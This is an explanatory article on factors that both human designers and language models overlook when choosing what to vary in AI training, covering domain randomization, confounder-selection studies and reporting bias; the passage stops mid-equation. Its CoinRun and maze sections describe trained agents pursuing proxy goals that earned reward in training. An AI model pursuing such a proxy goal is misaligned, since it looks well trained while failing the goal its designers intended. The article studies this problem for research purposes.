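# Shared blind spots of language models and human designers in choosing what to vary in training

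## What is a shared blind spot, and why does it matter for training?

A shared blind spot is a factor that affects what an AI system learns, but that both the people designing its training and the language model advising them overlook when choosing what to vary. A factor is any property of a training environment or dataset that someone could change, such as the lighting in a simulated room, the colour of an object or the length of a sentence. Many factors do harm only when nobody changes them. If a factor always accompanies the behaviour that earns reward, the system can learn to follow that factor, and it will look well trained until the factor and the rewarded behaviour no longer occur together.

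Designers have mostly chosen by hand which factors to vary in training, but language models now do part of this work. In *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, He and Xu (2026) survey robot training and describe systems such as DrEureka, in which a language model writes the reward and sets what the simulator varies. They leave open whether such delegation extends to safety-critical choices. One reason for doubt is that a model trained on human text may draw on the same ideas as the designers, in which case it saves them time but adds little protection against their blind spots.

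### How a confound becomes a proxy goal

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple two-dimensional video game. A character starts at the far left of a level, dodges monsters and obstacles, and collects a coin at the far right. Collecting the coin is the only source of reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test how well agents handle levels they have never seen. A generator therefore builds levels that vary widely in difficulty, but it always places the coin at the end.

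In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on this game by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward. Then they moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward did not favour the intended goal, and going right was apparently easier to learn. The end of the level was a confound, meaning a factor that accompanies the intended goal in training. Going right was a proxy goal, meaning one that earns the same reward as the intended goal in training but leads to different behaviour elsewhere.

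The agent still picked up some coins. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that an agent trained this way got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline agent. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues ran a cleaner check. When they made the coin invisible, the agent's reward hardly changed, because it had been bumping into coins on its way to somewhere else.

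When the coin is always in the same place, an agent can learn more than one proxy for it. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable, and the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. Yet the agent's critic, the component that estimates future reward, assigned the highest value to standing at the wall. A designer only needs to identify the coin's position as a factor and vary it, without predicting which proxy will emerge. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agent pursued it far more often.

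Physical robots show the same mechanism. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, fine-tuned π0, a large pretrained robot model, on demonstrations that paired each of two camera viewpoints with its own instruction. Then they filmed from one viewpoint and gave the instruction that belonged to the other. The arm did what the viewpoint had meant in training and disregarded the words. In their notation, $u$ stands for the factors that should determine the action and $v$ for all the rest. A shortcut becomes possible when

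$$p_{\text{train}}(u,v) \neq p_{\text{train}}(u)\,p_{\text{train}}(v),$$

that is, when knowing the irrelevant factors helps to guess the relevant ones.

The researchers in these experiments built the confound on purpose, but in other cases people found confounds afterwards. Shah and colleagues collect examples from medical imaging, including a skin-lesion classifier that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler, which few people would think of first when setting out to detect tumours.

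### What domain randomization protects against

The usual defence is domain randomization, which means training across many versions of an environment in which chosen factors vary at random. Tobin, Fong and colleagues introduced its visual form in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They wanted a network to locate objects on a real table after seeing only crude simulated images, so they varied the textures, the lights, the camera's position and angle, the image noise, and the number and shape of distractor objects. The detector located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. The researchers chose these factors themselves and deliberately left out others, such as the height of the table.

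*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) writes each observation as $o(x,e)$, where $x$ holds the relevant properties, $e$ holds the irrelevant ones, and the two are independent. Training minimises the average error over both. If the correct answer $y$ does not depend on $e$, using $e$ cannot reduce that error, so training favours ignoring it. This argument covers only the properties the designers put into $e$. The network can still use a property as a cue if they left it fixed or if it varies with $x$.

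An omission can also be hard to see. When Tobin and colleagues left distractors out of training, the average error on real images of a single object rose only from 1.3 to 1.5 cm, but on images with distractors it rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. Someone who forgot distractors in both training and testing would have concluded that nothing was wrong.

Theoretical results have the same limit. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) prove bounds on how much performance a system loses when it moves from simulator to reality, but they assume that the simulator can already produce the real environment. In practice, that assumption holds only if someone's list of what to vary covers the real environment.

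A better search inside the simulator is still limited to the levels its designers specified. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, replaced random sampling of levels with an adversary that searches for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. With random sampling, known as domain randomization, agents learned proxy goals in two of the three maze games until roughly 10% of training levels separated the proxy from the true goal. In the third game, about 1% was enough to prevent this. Adversarial training usually needed far fewer of these levels, because the adversary found and replayed them. But the method's guarantee holds only within the space of specified levels, so the adversary can't expose a proxy goal if no level in that space separates it from the true one.

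There is some evidence that varying some factors in training also protects a system against changes in factors nobody varied. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI trained a robot hand in a heavily randomized simulator, and the real hand could still turn the cube while wearing a rubber glove, with fingers strapped together, or under a blanket. It had trained on none of these conditions, though OpenAI did not quantify the result. This evidence deserves some weight, but it concerns skill more than goals, and a system can cope with such changes while still pursuing the wrong goal. A glove changes friction, which had been varied in training, and no glove had ever been a proxy for a solved cube.

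### A robot, a dock and four cells

Suppose a robot learns, in a simulator and then in one warehouse, to carry boxes to a marked dock. Almost anyone asked what to vary in training would name the lighting, the floor texture and the colour of the boxes. Two other factors are harder to think of. The robot's camera compresses its video, so the dock's striped marking leaves a faint blocky pattern in the picture. The dock also has a motor that hums whenever the dock is open, and the robot's microphone picks up the sound. The robot could learn to head for the blocky pattern or for the hum. Either strategy would earn full reward until a software update changed the compression or somebody started a similar motor on the other side of the building.

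Take the list that the warehouse's engineers write and the list that a language model writes, and sort the factors by who names them:

| | The model names it | The model does not name it |
|---|---|---|
| **People name it** | lighting, floor texture, box colour | the forklift that staff always park beside the dock |
| **People do not name it** | small shifts in the camera's angle | the compression pattern around the marking, the sound of the dock's motor |

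The robot and the placements are invented. The forklift is in its cell because thinking of it takes local knowledge. The camera angle is in its cell because published robotics work routinely varies it, while engineers who bolted the camera down might not think to.

The compression pattern has turned up in real detectors and datasets. *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) examined detectors for telling AI-generated images from photographs, and found that they partly detect JPEG compression, the common way of shrinking image files. One such detector recognised 80.4% of uncompressed photographs as real, and 100% of the same photographs after heavy compression. Two years later, when the confound was already in print, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, built and deployed a detector of this type, then found that the JPEG header alone was enough to separate real from synthetic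 images in one of their two test sets. So the bottom-right cell holds whatever two particular lists left out on a particular occasion, which may include things that people or models already know.

### Coverage, overlap and what both lists miss

Let $a$ be the number of factors that both name, $b$ those that only people name, $c$ those that only the model names, and $d$ those that neither names. Count only factors that matter to the trained system's behaviour. Then:

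- Coverage is the share of those factors that a list contains: $(a+b)/(a+b+c+d)$ for the people, $(a+c)/(a+b+c+d)$ for the model, and $(a+b+c)/(a+b+c+d)$ for both lists together.
- Overlap is the share of all named factors that appear on both lists: $a/(a+b+c)$.
- The shared blind spots are the $d$ factors in the last cell.

The formula for overlap does not contain $d$. The table shows the effect of this for three imaginary warehouses. Its last column gives the overlap in what is missed, $d/(b+c+d)$, which is the share of factors absent from at least one list that are absent from both.

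| Warehouse | Both name | Only people | Only the model | Neither | Overlap in naming | Combined coverage | Overlap in missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 8 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 80% | 25% | 94% |
| C | 2 | 4 | 4 | 30 | 20% | 25% | 79% |

Comparing the two lists can't distinguish A from B. In A the lists agree because they include everything, whereas in B they agree but include only the obvious quarter. High overlap between what people and models name therefore doesn't prove that they miss the same things, and C shows that low overlap doesn't rule it out.

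A large blind spot can arise because both lists are short, even if the model doesn't think like its users. In C, each list misses 34 of the 40 factors. If the misses were independent, about 29 factors would be missing from both lists ($40 \times 0.85 \times 0.85$). The actual number is 30, so the shortness of the lists is enough to explain the blind spot. In B, each list misses 31 factors. Independent misses would overlap on about 24, but the actual overlap is 30. This excess is error correlation, the tendency of two proposers to miss the same items more often than independent ones would. Longer lists help in C, but in B they help only if the extra entries come from a new source.

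Except in invented examples, we can't look up $d$ in a table. We can estimate it from two lists, but only by assuming something about how their omissions are related, which is what we want to find out.

### Listing, choosing and judging

Experiments on "what models suggest" often mix three different tasks. With the box-carrying robot they look like this:

- *Listing*: What should we vary before we train this robot?
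- *Choosing*: Here are twenty factors; which should we vary?
- *Judging*: Could the sound of the dock's motor mislead the robot?

Only listing tests whether a factor comes to mind. In a choosing task, whoever writes the options has already done the listing, and no one can choose a factor that was left out. Judging is easier still, because the question names the factor. A model could always agree that a motor's hum is a plausible confound without ever proposing it. Likewise, people can miss the problem with rulers in skin photographs but see it as soon as someone mentions it.

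The scores are also not interchangeable, because a list is scored on coverage, while a choice or a judgement is scored on accuracy, including the rate of false alarms. High accuracy is weak evidence about the last cell of the table. But when a proposer judges well and lists badly, this suggests that it has the relevant knowledge and fails to retrieve it, which better prompting might fix.

Much of the automation in robotics chooses how to vary parameters that people have already listed. The OpenAI team's method, automatic domain randomization, widens each parameter's range as the robot hand improves, but people had already exposed those parameters in the simulator. In *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019) optimised the distributions of nine parameters for one simulated robot and fifteen for another. If people leave out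 motor noise, neither method can add it.

### A missing factor and a narrow range

A factor on the list can still cause failures if the designers vary it too little. For example, the warehouse team might list lighting and train the robot under lamps from dim to bright, but never with low sun across the floor. The robot may then fail on a winter afternoon.

How widely a factor must vary depends on the task. In CoinRun, Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level taught the agent to seek it anywhere. In a maze where Langosco and colleagues placed the reward, a piece of cheese, within a region around one corner, the agent kept using the corner as a proxy until that region was quite large. Both games varied much the same factor, the position of the reward, but a modest range was enough only in CoinRun.

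Range also has a large effect on ordinary performance. Vuong and colleagues started from default settings and tuned only the distributions of parameters already on the list. Performance after transfer from one simulator to another rose by an average of 102% for one robot and 80% for the other. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* compares two block-turning policies that were trained for the same length of time and differed only in their distribution of environments. On the real hand, the policy trained with hand-set ranges averaged 2.7 successes in a row, while the one trained with automatically widened ranges averaged 13.3.

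Width alone is still not sufficient, since a varied factor must also vary independently of the goal. Xing and colleagues raised the number of camera viewpoints in a simulated task from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, and success on new combinations fell to zero. Their mathematics shows why. For two sets of demonstrations with no viewpoints and no tasks in common, the normalised mutual information between viewpoint and task, a measure of how far one reveals the other, is

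$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{4}{C+4},$$

where $C$ adds up the variety within each set, in bits. More variety shrinks the ratio, but the viewpoint still reveals which set a demonstration came from. What breaks the link is shared material. With the π0 arm, the researchers added demonstrations of a third object filmed from *both* viewpoints, and success on the mismatched combinations rose from 0.2 to 0.75.

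These faults differ in how easily a designer can repair them. A computer can search for a better range or mix once the factor is a setting in the simulator, but somebody has to think of a missing factor before a computer can search over it. Coverage is a generous measure because it gives full credit for listing a factor, whatever its range or mix, so it counts the lighting as covered even on that winter afternoon.

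## Do models name the same factors as human experts?

Nobody seems to have asked robot engineers and a language model separately what to vary in the same simulator and then compared the two lists. Existing comparisons address related questions, and in most of them the model chose from a menu or judged a factor that somebody had already named. They are fairly good evidence of how far models agree with experts about known factors, but much weaker evidence of what a model would list unprompted. The one real exception is a study of security risks in which models named valid risks that people had left out.

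### Choosing from a simulator's settings

In DrEureka, GPT-4 decided what a robot simulator should vary, and real robots then tested the decision. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, split the work into three stages:

1. *Writing the reward.* GPT-4 reads the simulator's code and a description of the task, which includes a request for safe behaviour, and writes several candidate reward functions. A program trains a policy on each one in simulation and returns the scores, and GPT-4 revises its code over several rounds.
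2. *Finding workable ranges.* A program takes the best policy so far, which has trained without any randomization, and runs it in altered simulators. It changes one physics parameter at a time, leaves the others at their default values, and records whether the robot still succeeds. GPT-4 plays no part in this stage.
3. *Choosing what to vary.* GPT-4 receives the parameters with their workable ranges, picks which ones to randomize, and sets a range for each. It did this 16 times, and the researchers trained policies on all 16 configurations and tested them on the real robot.

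The second stage is simple enough to write down. Let $R_p$ be the values that the program tries for parameter $p$, and let $F$ equal 1 when the policy $\pi$ still succeeds. The lower and upper limits are

$$l_p=\min\{r\in R_p : F(\pi; p=r)=1\},\qquad h_p=\max\{r\in R_p : F(\pi; p=r)=1\}.$$

For a four-legged robot learning to run, GPT-4 received 13 parameters: friction, bounciness, added mass, shifts in the centre of mass, motor strength, two controller gains, four joint properties, sideways pushes and gravity. The robot's target was 2 metres per second on a five-metre track. Every policy in the table trained on the same reward, which GPT-4 wrote, so the rows differ only in how the simulator varied.

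| Source of the randomization | Mean speed on the real robot (m/s) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the workable ranges, average of 16 | 1.66 |
| The full workable ranges, used directly | 1.43 |
| Human designers | 1.35 |
| No randomization | 1.21 |
| Random choices within the workable ranges | 0.98 |
| GPT-4 without the workable ranges | 0.09 |

GPT-4 clearly chose better than chance from the same information. It also beat a conventional numerical search inside the same ranges, which reached 1.46 even though it got feedback from the real robot. But the second stage accounts for most of the result. The robot still ran when the ranges were used without GPT-4, but when GPT-4 worked without them, the policies were so jerky that the researchers scored 15 of the 16 as zero. GPT-4's lead over using the full ranges directly is also modest compared with the standard deviations of the results, which were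 0.25 and 0.45.

None of this could have revealed a factor that people had missed, because Ma and colleagues define the task as picking a subset $\{p\}\subseteq\mathcal{P}$, where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of physics parameters that people had already built into the simulator. In the four-cell table of the warehouse, every parameter GPT-4 could pick is therefore in the top row, among the factors that people name. GPT-4 could move a parameter from "the model names it" to "the model does not name it" by leaving it out, but it could not put anything in the bottom row, which is for factors that people do not name.

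The same limit applies to an argument about memorization. GPT-4 may have seen the human designers' settings in public code, but Ma and colleagues reply that if it had remembered those numbers, it wouldn't have failed so badly when the prompt left out the ranges. That is a fair point about the numbers, but the prompt named the parameters either way, so the test can't show whether GPT-4's ideas about *what* matters come from the same robotics code and papers that the designers read. GPT-4's stated reasons were sensible and unsurprising. It kept bounciness low because the task wasn't about bouncing, and it varied gravity slightly to stand in for gentle slopes.

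A factor that the simulator can't represent does not always cause trouble. Ma and colleagues also trained the robot to balance on a yoga ball, although their simulator could not accurately model a soft, bouncy ball. The real robot, loosely strapped to a support, still stayed on for 15.4 seconds on average. He and Xu describe a less successful case from 2018, in which randomizing the physics was not enough to get a four-legged robot walking outside the simulator. Its designers first had to build a better model of the motors, because no choice among the existing settings would have fixed the problem.

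Later systems have given models more freedom over the reward, but not much more over the list of factors. *AURA* (Zhu, Tanaka and Hong, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to plan multi-stage training for a small humanoid robot. The prompt allows the model to add reward terms, but for randomization it instructs the model to keep every entry of an existing file and adjust only the numbers. That file covers friction, the motors, the positions and masses of body parts, and the terrain. GPT-4.1 therefore had, if anything, less say over what to vary than GPT-4 had in DrEureka, where GPT-4 could drop a parameter.

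AURA gives some evidence of what engineers know and models miss. Zhu and colleagues found that their models could not work out from the robot's description file how its hip drive and leg linkage behave, or that its small feet make slow stepping nearly impossible. This is local knowledge, like the forklift beside the dock. They also report that training from human-designed rewards gave worse results than training without them, and suspect that the experts' rewards steered the model towards a merely decent solution. If the same happens with factors, showing a model the human list before asking for its own would be a mistake, but nobody has tested this for factors.

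A coding agent that could edit the simulator's code would not be limited to a fixed menu, because it could add settings that nobody had exposed. *SimEX* (2026) aims to extend coding agents from writing and debugging software to working with robots in the physical world. Even with access to the code, an agent would find it much easier to correct the value of friction than to notice that the simulator has no motor noise, and only the latter would fill a gap in the designers' list.

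### Judging variables from a heart trial

Medical statisticians have argued about such lists for longer. They call a variable a confounder if it influences both the treatment and the outcome, which makes the two correlate even when the treatment does nothing. An AI system that learns from a confound makes much the same mistake as a doctor who credits that treatment for the outcome.

The Coronary Drug Project, a trial that ran from 1965 to 1985 in men who had survived a heart attack, provides an unusually clean outside check on lists of confounders. Among the men given a placebo, the death rate was 13.1 percentage points lower in those who took it as instructed than in those who did not. A placebo is very unlikely to have saved that many lives, so nearly all of the gap must come from other differences between the men, and adjusting for a complete list of confounders should bring it close to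 zero. In 1980, the trial's investigators adjusted for the confounders on their list and reduced the gap only to 9.4 points. Reanalyses from 2016 onwards reduced it to 2.5, partly through a better choice of variables and partly through better statistical methods.

Huntington-Klein and Murray (2024), in *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?*, tested whether language models could pick out the confounders. They asked GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge 172 variables. Each prompt named a variable in a setting with an unnamed "medication X". Some variables came from the experts' lists of 1980, 2016 and 2024. Others were ones the experts had considered and dropped, and 60 were unlikely candidates from the trial's records, such as hair loss and blood type.

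When asked directly whether each variable was a confounder, the models did well on the 1980 list but much worse on the variables added in 2016, of which only GPT-4o accepted at least half. All ten additions are medicines and conditions, such as the heart drug digitalis, that were already on the 1980 list as measured at the start of the trial. The reanalysis measured them again later. The variable lists therefore don't support the conclusion that models know the factors people have discussed for decades and miss newer ones. The models may have done worse on the additions because of odd phrases such as a "history of angina" at follow-up.

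The variables that experts added in 2024 are a somewhat better test, and the results point the other way. They include depression, alcohol use, education, occupation and diabetes, which are among the most discussed topics in public health. The models accepted only 53–63% of the variables in this group, although nearly half of them are again follow-up measurements. If models simply favoured the most discussed factors, they should have accepted more of these. The study therefore gives little evidence for or against the idea that models prefer much-discussed factors.

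It gives clearer evidence that the models could hardly tell good candidates from bad ones. Huntington-Klein and Murray also tried an indirect method, asking separately whether a variable was related to taking the pills and to dying. With this method, Claude 3.5 Sonnet called 80–86% of the expert-selected variables confounders, which sounds good until one sees that it also called 65–74% of the rejected ones confounders. A "yes" at those rates multiplies the odds that the experts had selected a variable by

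$$\frac{0.80}{0.74}\approx 1.1 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{0.86}{0.65}\approx 1.3.$$

If one candidate in ten is a real confounder, a "yes" from the model raises the chance that a candidate is a confounder from 10% to between 11% and 13%. The scoring probably made the results worse, because it also counted a variable as a confounder when the model said it was related to the outcome but not causally.

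The answers also depended on things that should not matter. In one test, the researchers changed only the position of the "Not sure" option, moving it from the end to the beginning. They sorted each variable by whether a model called it a confounder never, sometimes or always over ten tries. The category changed for 36.7% of variables with Claude and 65.7% with GPT-4o. Some of those changes would have happened anyway, since repeating an identical question often gave mixed answers. Complete reversals between never and always, which are harder to attribute to chance, affected 4.6% of variables with Claude and 16.3% with GPT-4o.

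Huntington-Klein and Murray concede that the experts may be wrong where the models disagree with them. (Murray also co-wrote the 2016 reanalysis, so she helped to make one of the reference lists.) A model that agreed with the experts on every variable would share their blind spots and be useless as a second proposer. A designer wants a model that disagrees with the experts and turns out to be right. These models probably offered little correct disagreement, as Huntington-Klein and Murray also argue, because their answers were unstable. Some verdicts reversed when "Not sure" was moved to the top of the list of options.

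The study asked models to list confounders only once, to check that the trial was in their training data. The researchers named the trial and openly asked GPT-4o and Claude which confounders people had suggested for it. Both models had apparently been trained on text about the trial, since they gave many confounders from the 1980 paper, but their lists were incomplete and too generic to score.

All of these results are for models from 2024. Huntington-Klein and Murray designed their code so that others could repeat the test on later models, but nobody seems to have published a rerun. The closest newer result is more favourable to the models. *SurroPilot* (2026) had several models select variables for analysing a clinical trial and compared their selections with an expert's. GPT-5.4 recovered 88% of the background variables the expert selected and the smaller GPT-5.4-nano recovered 91%, far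 more than the older open models Llama-3 and Qwen2.5-14B. The dataset supplied the options, so the models only had to choose among them.

It would be natural to take 88% as good news about coverage, but the score can't carry that meaning. In the notation of the four cells, recall and precision against an expert's list are

$$\text{recall}=\frac{a}{a+b},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{a}{a+c}.$$

Like overlap, neither measure contains $d$. Precision also falls as $c$, the number of factors that only the model names, rises, even though those factors are the reason to consult a model. In the imaginary warehouse B, the model would score 89% on both measures while naming only 9 of the 40 factors. GPT-5.4's result is equally consistent with a model that knows the field thoroughly and one that shares the experts' omissions.

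### Filling a gap in a known diagram

Benchmarks that ask models to identify missing variables come closer to the task of listing factors. In *Hypothesizing Missing Causal Variables with LLMs*, Sheth, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2024) used seven causal diagrams, which link variables with arrows from cause to effect. They deleted a variable from a diagram, described the rest in words and asked a model what was missing.

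In the easiest version, the model chose from several options, only one of which was related to the subject. GPT-4 got every answer right on most of the diagrams. Sheth and colleagues suspected that models could do this by recognizing the topic, so they made the wrong options harder to rule out by including a second variable deleted from the same diagram. The better models still did well.

Then they removed the options and asked for five suggestions. GPT-4's best suggestion had an average similarity to the deleted variable of 0.50 out of 1 when a program compared the meanings of the two phrases, and 0.73 when another language model judged the match in context. These scores can't be compared directly with the multiple-choice accuracies, so the experiment doesn't measure exactly how much harder it is to suggest variables than to choose from options. It does show that GPT-4 often came close to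 the missing variable without any options.

Models came closer to naming the missing variable when it was in the middle of a causal chain, or was a common effect of several causes, than when it had no causes in the diagram. They also did better when it had more arrows to and from the variables they were shown. Both patterns are a problem for anyone designing training. Warehouse lighting or camera compression would normally have no cause in such a diagram. And a factor that the designers overlooked will have few connections to the ones they wrote down, because they never thought about how it connects.

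Scores on confounders varied a lot with the subject and the model. GPT-4 scored 0.95 on a diagram of protein signalling, 0.73 on one for medical monitoring and 0.78 on one for insurance. GPT-3.5 scored 0.40, 0.49 and 0.67 on the same three diagrams. The small open model Mistral beat GPT-4 on medical monitoring with 0.85 but scored only 0.20 on protein signalling.

Most of these diagrams are old and public, so a model might have memorized them. Sheth and colleagues reply that one of them, a diagram of Alzheimer's disease by five experts, appeared after the models' announced training cut-off. GPT-4 scored 0.98 on it with the language-model judge, which is good evidence that it had not memorized the diagram. But GPT-4 could still have been trained on the same Alzheimer's research that the five experts had read, which could give it the same blind spots.

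The benchmark also covers only the causes its makers thought of. A suggestion earns credit only if it resembles the variable deleted from the diagram, so a valid cause that the makers left out scores no better than an irrelevant one. *Before the Action* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for generating hypotheses, makes this objection to reference lists in general, because a given situation usually supports several reasonable hypotheses and matching against a fixed set undercounts those outside it. A model that proposes useful causes can therefore score low, and a high score mainly shows that a model can reconstruct what people have already drawn.

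Some researchers have gone beyond known diagrams and asked models for variables missing from a dataset. In *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?* (2025), one model reviewed causal links proposed by another and named several confounders that were not in the data. *Mitigating Hidden Confounding by Progressive Confounder Imputation via Large Language Models* (2025) turns this into a method in which a model reads the names and descriptions of the measured variables and proposes a new one. *VIGOR+* (2025) adds a loop in which a statistical model checks each proposal and the language model revises it based on the result.

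This is listing in the full sense, but researchers leave many variables they know about out of a dataset because measuring them is expensive. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) reports that four models named occupational dust and genetic susceptibility as unmeasured confounders in a smoking study. Published research had already linked both to smoking and to the lung disease being studied. Such proposals can still help a designer who hasn't read that research, but they belong in the cell for things that people name, if "people" means the whole field rather than one team.

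### Risks that the analysts had left out

The best evidence that models can add something comes from security. For *Beyond Words*, Esposito, Palagiano and colleagues (2024) worked with an Italian company that analyses risks for civil and military clients. They took short scenarios, such as a login system that nobody tested before release, from the company's finished analyses, along with the threats and weaknesses its analysts had recorded. Models and human experts analysed the same test set of 357 samples from 58 scenarios, and three senior reviewers judged the results.

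This was a listing task, but the vocabulary was partly fixed because analysts in this field match their findings to official tables of threats and vulnerabilities. Unlike in the other comparisons, if someone named a risk that was missing from the company's analysis, the reviewers could accept it as valid and add it to the reference list. A factor that only the model named could therefore count in its favour.

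| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Extended the reference list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 86% | 89% | 89% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 57% | 86% | 26% |
| GPT-4 with documents | 55% | 49% | 92% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 | 48% | 46% | 93% | 9% |
| GPT-3.5 with documents | 47% | 47% | 100% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 83% | 83% | 98% | 0% |

The models "with documents" could look up material such as regulations and standards before answering. The fine-tuned model had trained on the company's earlier analyses.

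Four of the five models found valid risks that the company's finished analyses had missed, and the human experts found none. Esposito and colleagues overstate this result when they conclude that models can discover risks that humans couldn't. The human experts were a system administrator with three years' experience and a cipher operator with five, though the paper elsewhere says there were three experts. The reviewers, who had between 15 and 45 years' experience, recognized the extra risks as valid once they saw them. People evidently knew enough to judge these risks but had failed to list them, and a second proposer might catch such omissions.

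The zeros in the last column look suspicious too. The human experts and the fine-tuned model also scored zero on a separate measure of whether an answer was clear enough to act on, and it is hard to believe that two security professionals wrote nothing useful about 58 scenarios. The format of the answers is a likelier explanation. The company's records are brief entries that list a coded threat beside a coded weakness, and the fine-tuned model had learned to answer in a similarly rigid form. If the experts did the same, the reviewers had little text in which to find additional risks, whereas the other models wrote freely. Esposito and colleagues don't discuss this possibility. It would shrink the difference between people and models, but it wouldn't show that the models' extra risks were wrong.

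The reviewers' judgements were less uniform than the paper suggests. It says they all agreed on the extended reference list before marking the answers. But the percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 174 (three reviewers times 58 scenarios), and GPT-4's 26% is 46 verdicts. Since 46 isn't divisible by three, the reviewers must have disagreed about at least one scenario.

GPT-3.5 with documents extended the list most often, but it also reported a threat in every sample, and more than half of those reports were wrong. Its recall was perfect and its accuracy equaled its precision, which happens only if a model never declares anything safe. A model that always reports a threat will sometimes report one that everybody else missed. That can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4 without documents was more accurate and more precise and still extended the list in a quarter of the verdicts.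 Access to documents also clearly helped, especially for GPT-3.5, so part of what the models added came from the regulations they had just read and not from their own prior.

False alarms do less harm in training environments than in security work, in one respect. If a model wrongly suggests that the colour of the warehouse door matters, the designers can vary the colour and lose only some computing time, while a security team has to investigate each warning and perhaps pay for a countermeasure. But designers can't vary everything. Ma and colleagues found that overly wide ranges made their robot strain and run more slowly, and someone has to build each new factor into the simulator. A list with a precision of 47% would be worth having at 20 entries, but probably not at 2,000.

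The omissions themselves are less comparable to those made in choosing what to vary in training. The official tables had already named the categories of threat, so the models were noticing that a known threat applied to a particular case. No table that a designer would think to consult listed the rulers in the skin photographs or the hum of the dock's motor. The scoring also covered only risks that somebody proposed, so a risk that the company's analysts, the experts and all five models overlooked would not have appeared in the results.

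## Why would a model's proposals concentrate on much-discussed factors?

The heart-trial study gave little evidence on whether models' proposals concentrate on much-discussed factors, and nobody seems to have counted how often a model names each factor when asked what to vary in training. The reasons to expect this concentration come mostly from how language models are trained. They learn from text, which covers some causes of failure far more than others. Later training can then make familiar answers more likely than equally good unfamiliar ones. Some factors hardly appear in text, because people can't see them or have no word for them.

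### Mentions and failures

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. This teaches it how often people write about something, which can differ a lot from how often that thing happens. Researchers call this difference reporting bias. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) repeats the well-known example of motorcycle crashes, which may be more common than plane crashes but appear far less often in news text.

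As a rough sketch, let $h_f$ be the number of failures that factor $f$ causes, and $w_f$ the average number of texts that people write about each of those failures. The number of texts linking $f$ to a failure is $h_f w_f$. A model trained on text learns something close to this product, but a designer wants to know $h_f$. Suppose that poor lighting has caused 100 robot failures, with 20 texts about each. Stray motor sounds have caused 50, but engineers traced and wrote up only five of them, once each. Lighting causes twice as many failures as motor sounds but has 400 times as many texts about it.

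Factors that never change are especially likely to go unmentioned. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that writers mention colour less often for objects that have one typical colour. Many confounds probably go unmentioned for the same reason. For example, nobody describing the warehouse would write that the dock's motor hums whenever the dock is open.

Reporting bias can also favour the unusual, because people discuss unusual events at length and leave ordinary ones unsaid, as *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) points out. Researchers retell the story of the ruler in the skin photographs because it is surprising, so a current model would probably name the ruler as a factor. A model is most likely to omit dull factors that people rarely discuss.

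Experiments suggest that repetition alone affects a model's answers about causes. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, searched the training text of two small open models and found that the models were more accurate on causal claims that the text stated more often. Frequent claims may be easier, so the researchers also made up 100 causal relations between nonsense words such as "blaonge" and "goloneke". They inserted each relation into documents 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times and fine-tuned a model on those documents. Accuracy rose with the number of mentions, although none of the relations had any importance in the world.

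That experiment used small models and tested judging rather than listing, so it is weak evidence of what a large model would list. How often a claim is mentioned is also a fairly good guide to whether it is true. In the training text that Feng and colleagues searched, correct causal claims outnumbered incorrect ones by about 12 to one. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models for the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large models overcome some kinds of reporting bias. But a model can work out the colour of grass from many indirect clues, and it would have few clues to a confound that nobody has noticed.

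Choosing references for a scientific paper is closer to listing, because the model has to recall items from memory. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked the references that ten models suggested. Among those that existed, the median number of citations ranged from 359 to 1,132 across models, whereas the typical paper in the same fields had 50 to 100. Human authors favour famous papers too, so comparing the models with them is more informative. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed citation sentences from 1,746 papers on language processing and had six models fill the gaps. The models generally chose papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those the human authors chose. The gap was much smaller when the sentence criticised or contrasted with the cited work, and in those cases two models chose less-cited papers than people did.

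These ratios may overstate the effect, because the researchers could match only 40–82% of the models' references to real papers. If models invent references more often when they try to cite obscure work, discarding the invented ones makes the models seem to favor famous papers more than they do. Still, this is the best available evidence that models recall the much-discussed items in a field more readily than its experts do.

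### How preference training can sharpen the bias

After learning to predict text, most models go through preference training, in which raters compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favour familiar text, and that this bias causes mode collapse, the tendency to give a few typical answers far too often. In their model, the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

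$$r(x,y)=s(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_0(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x).$$

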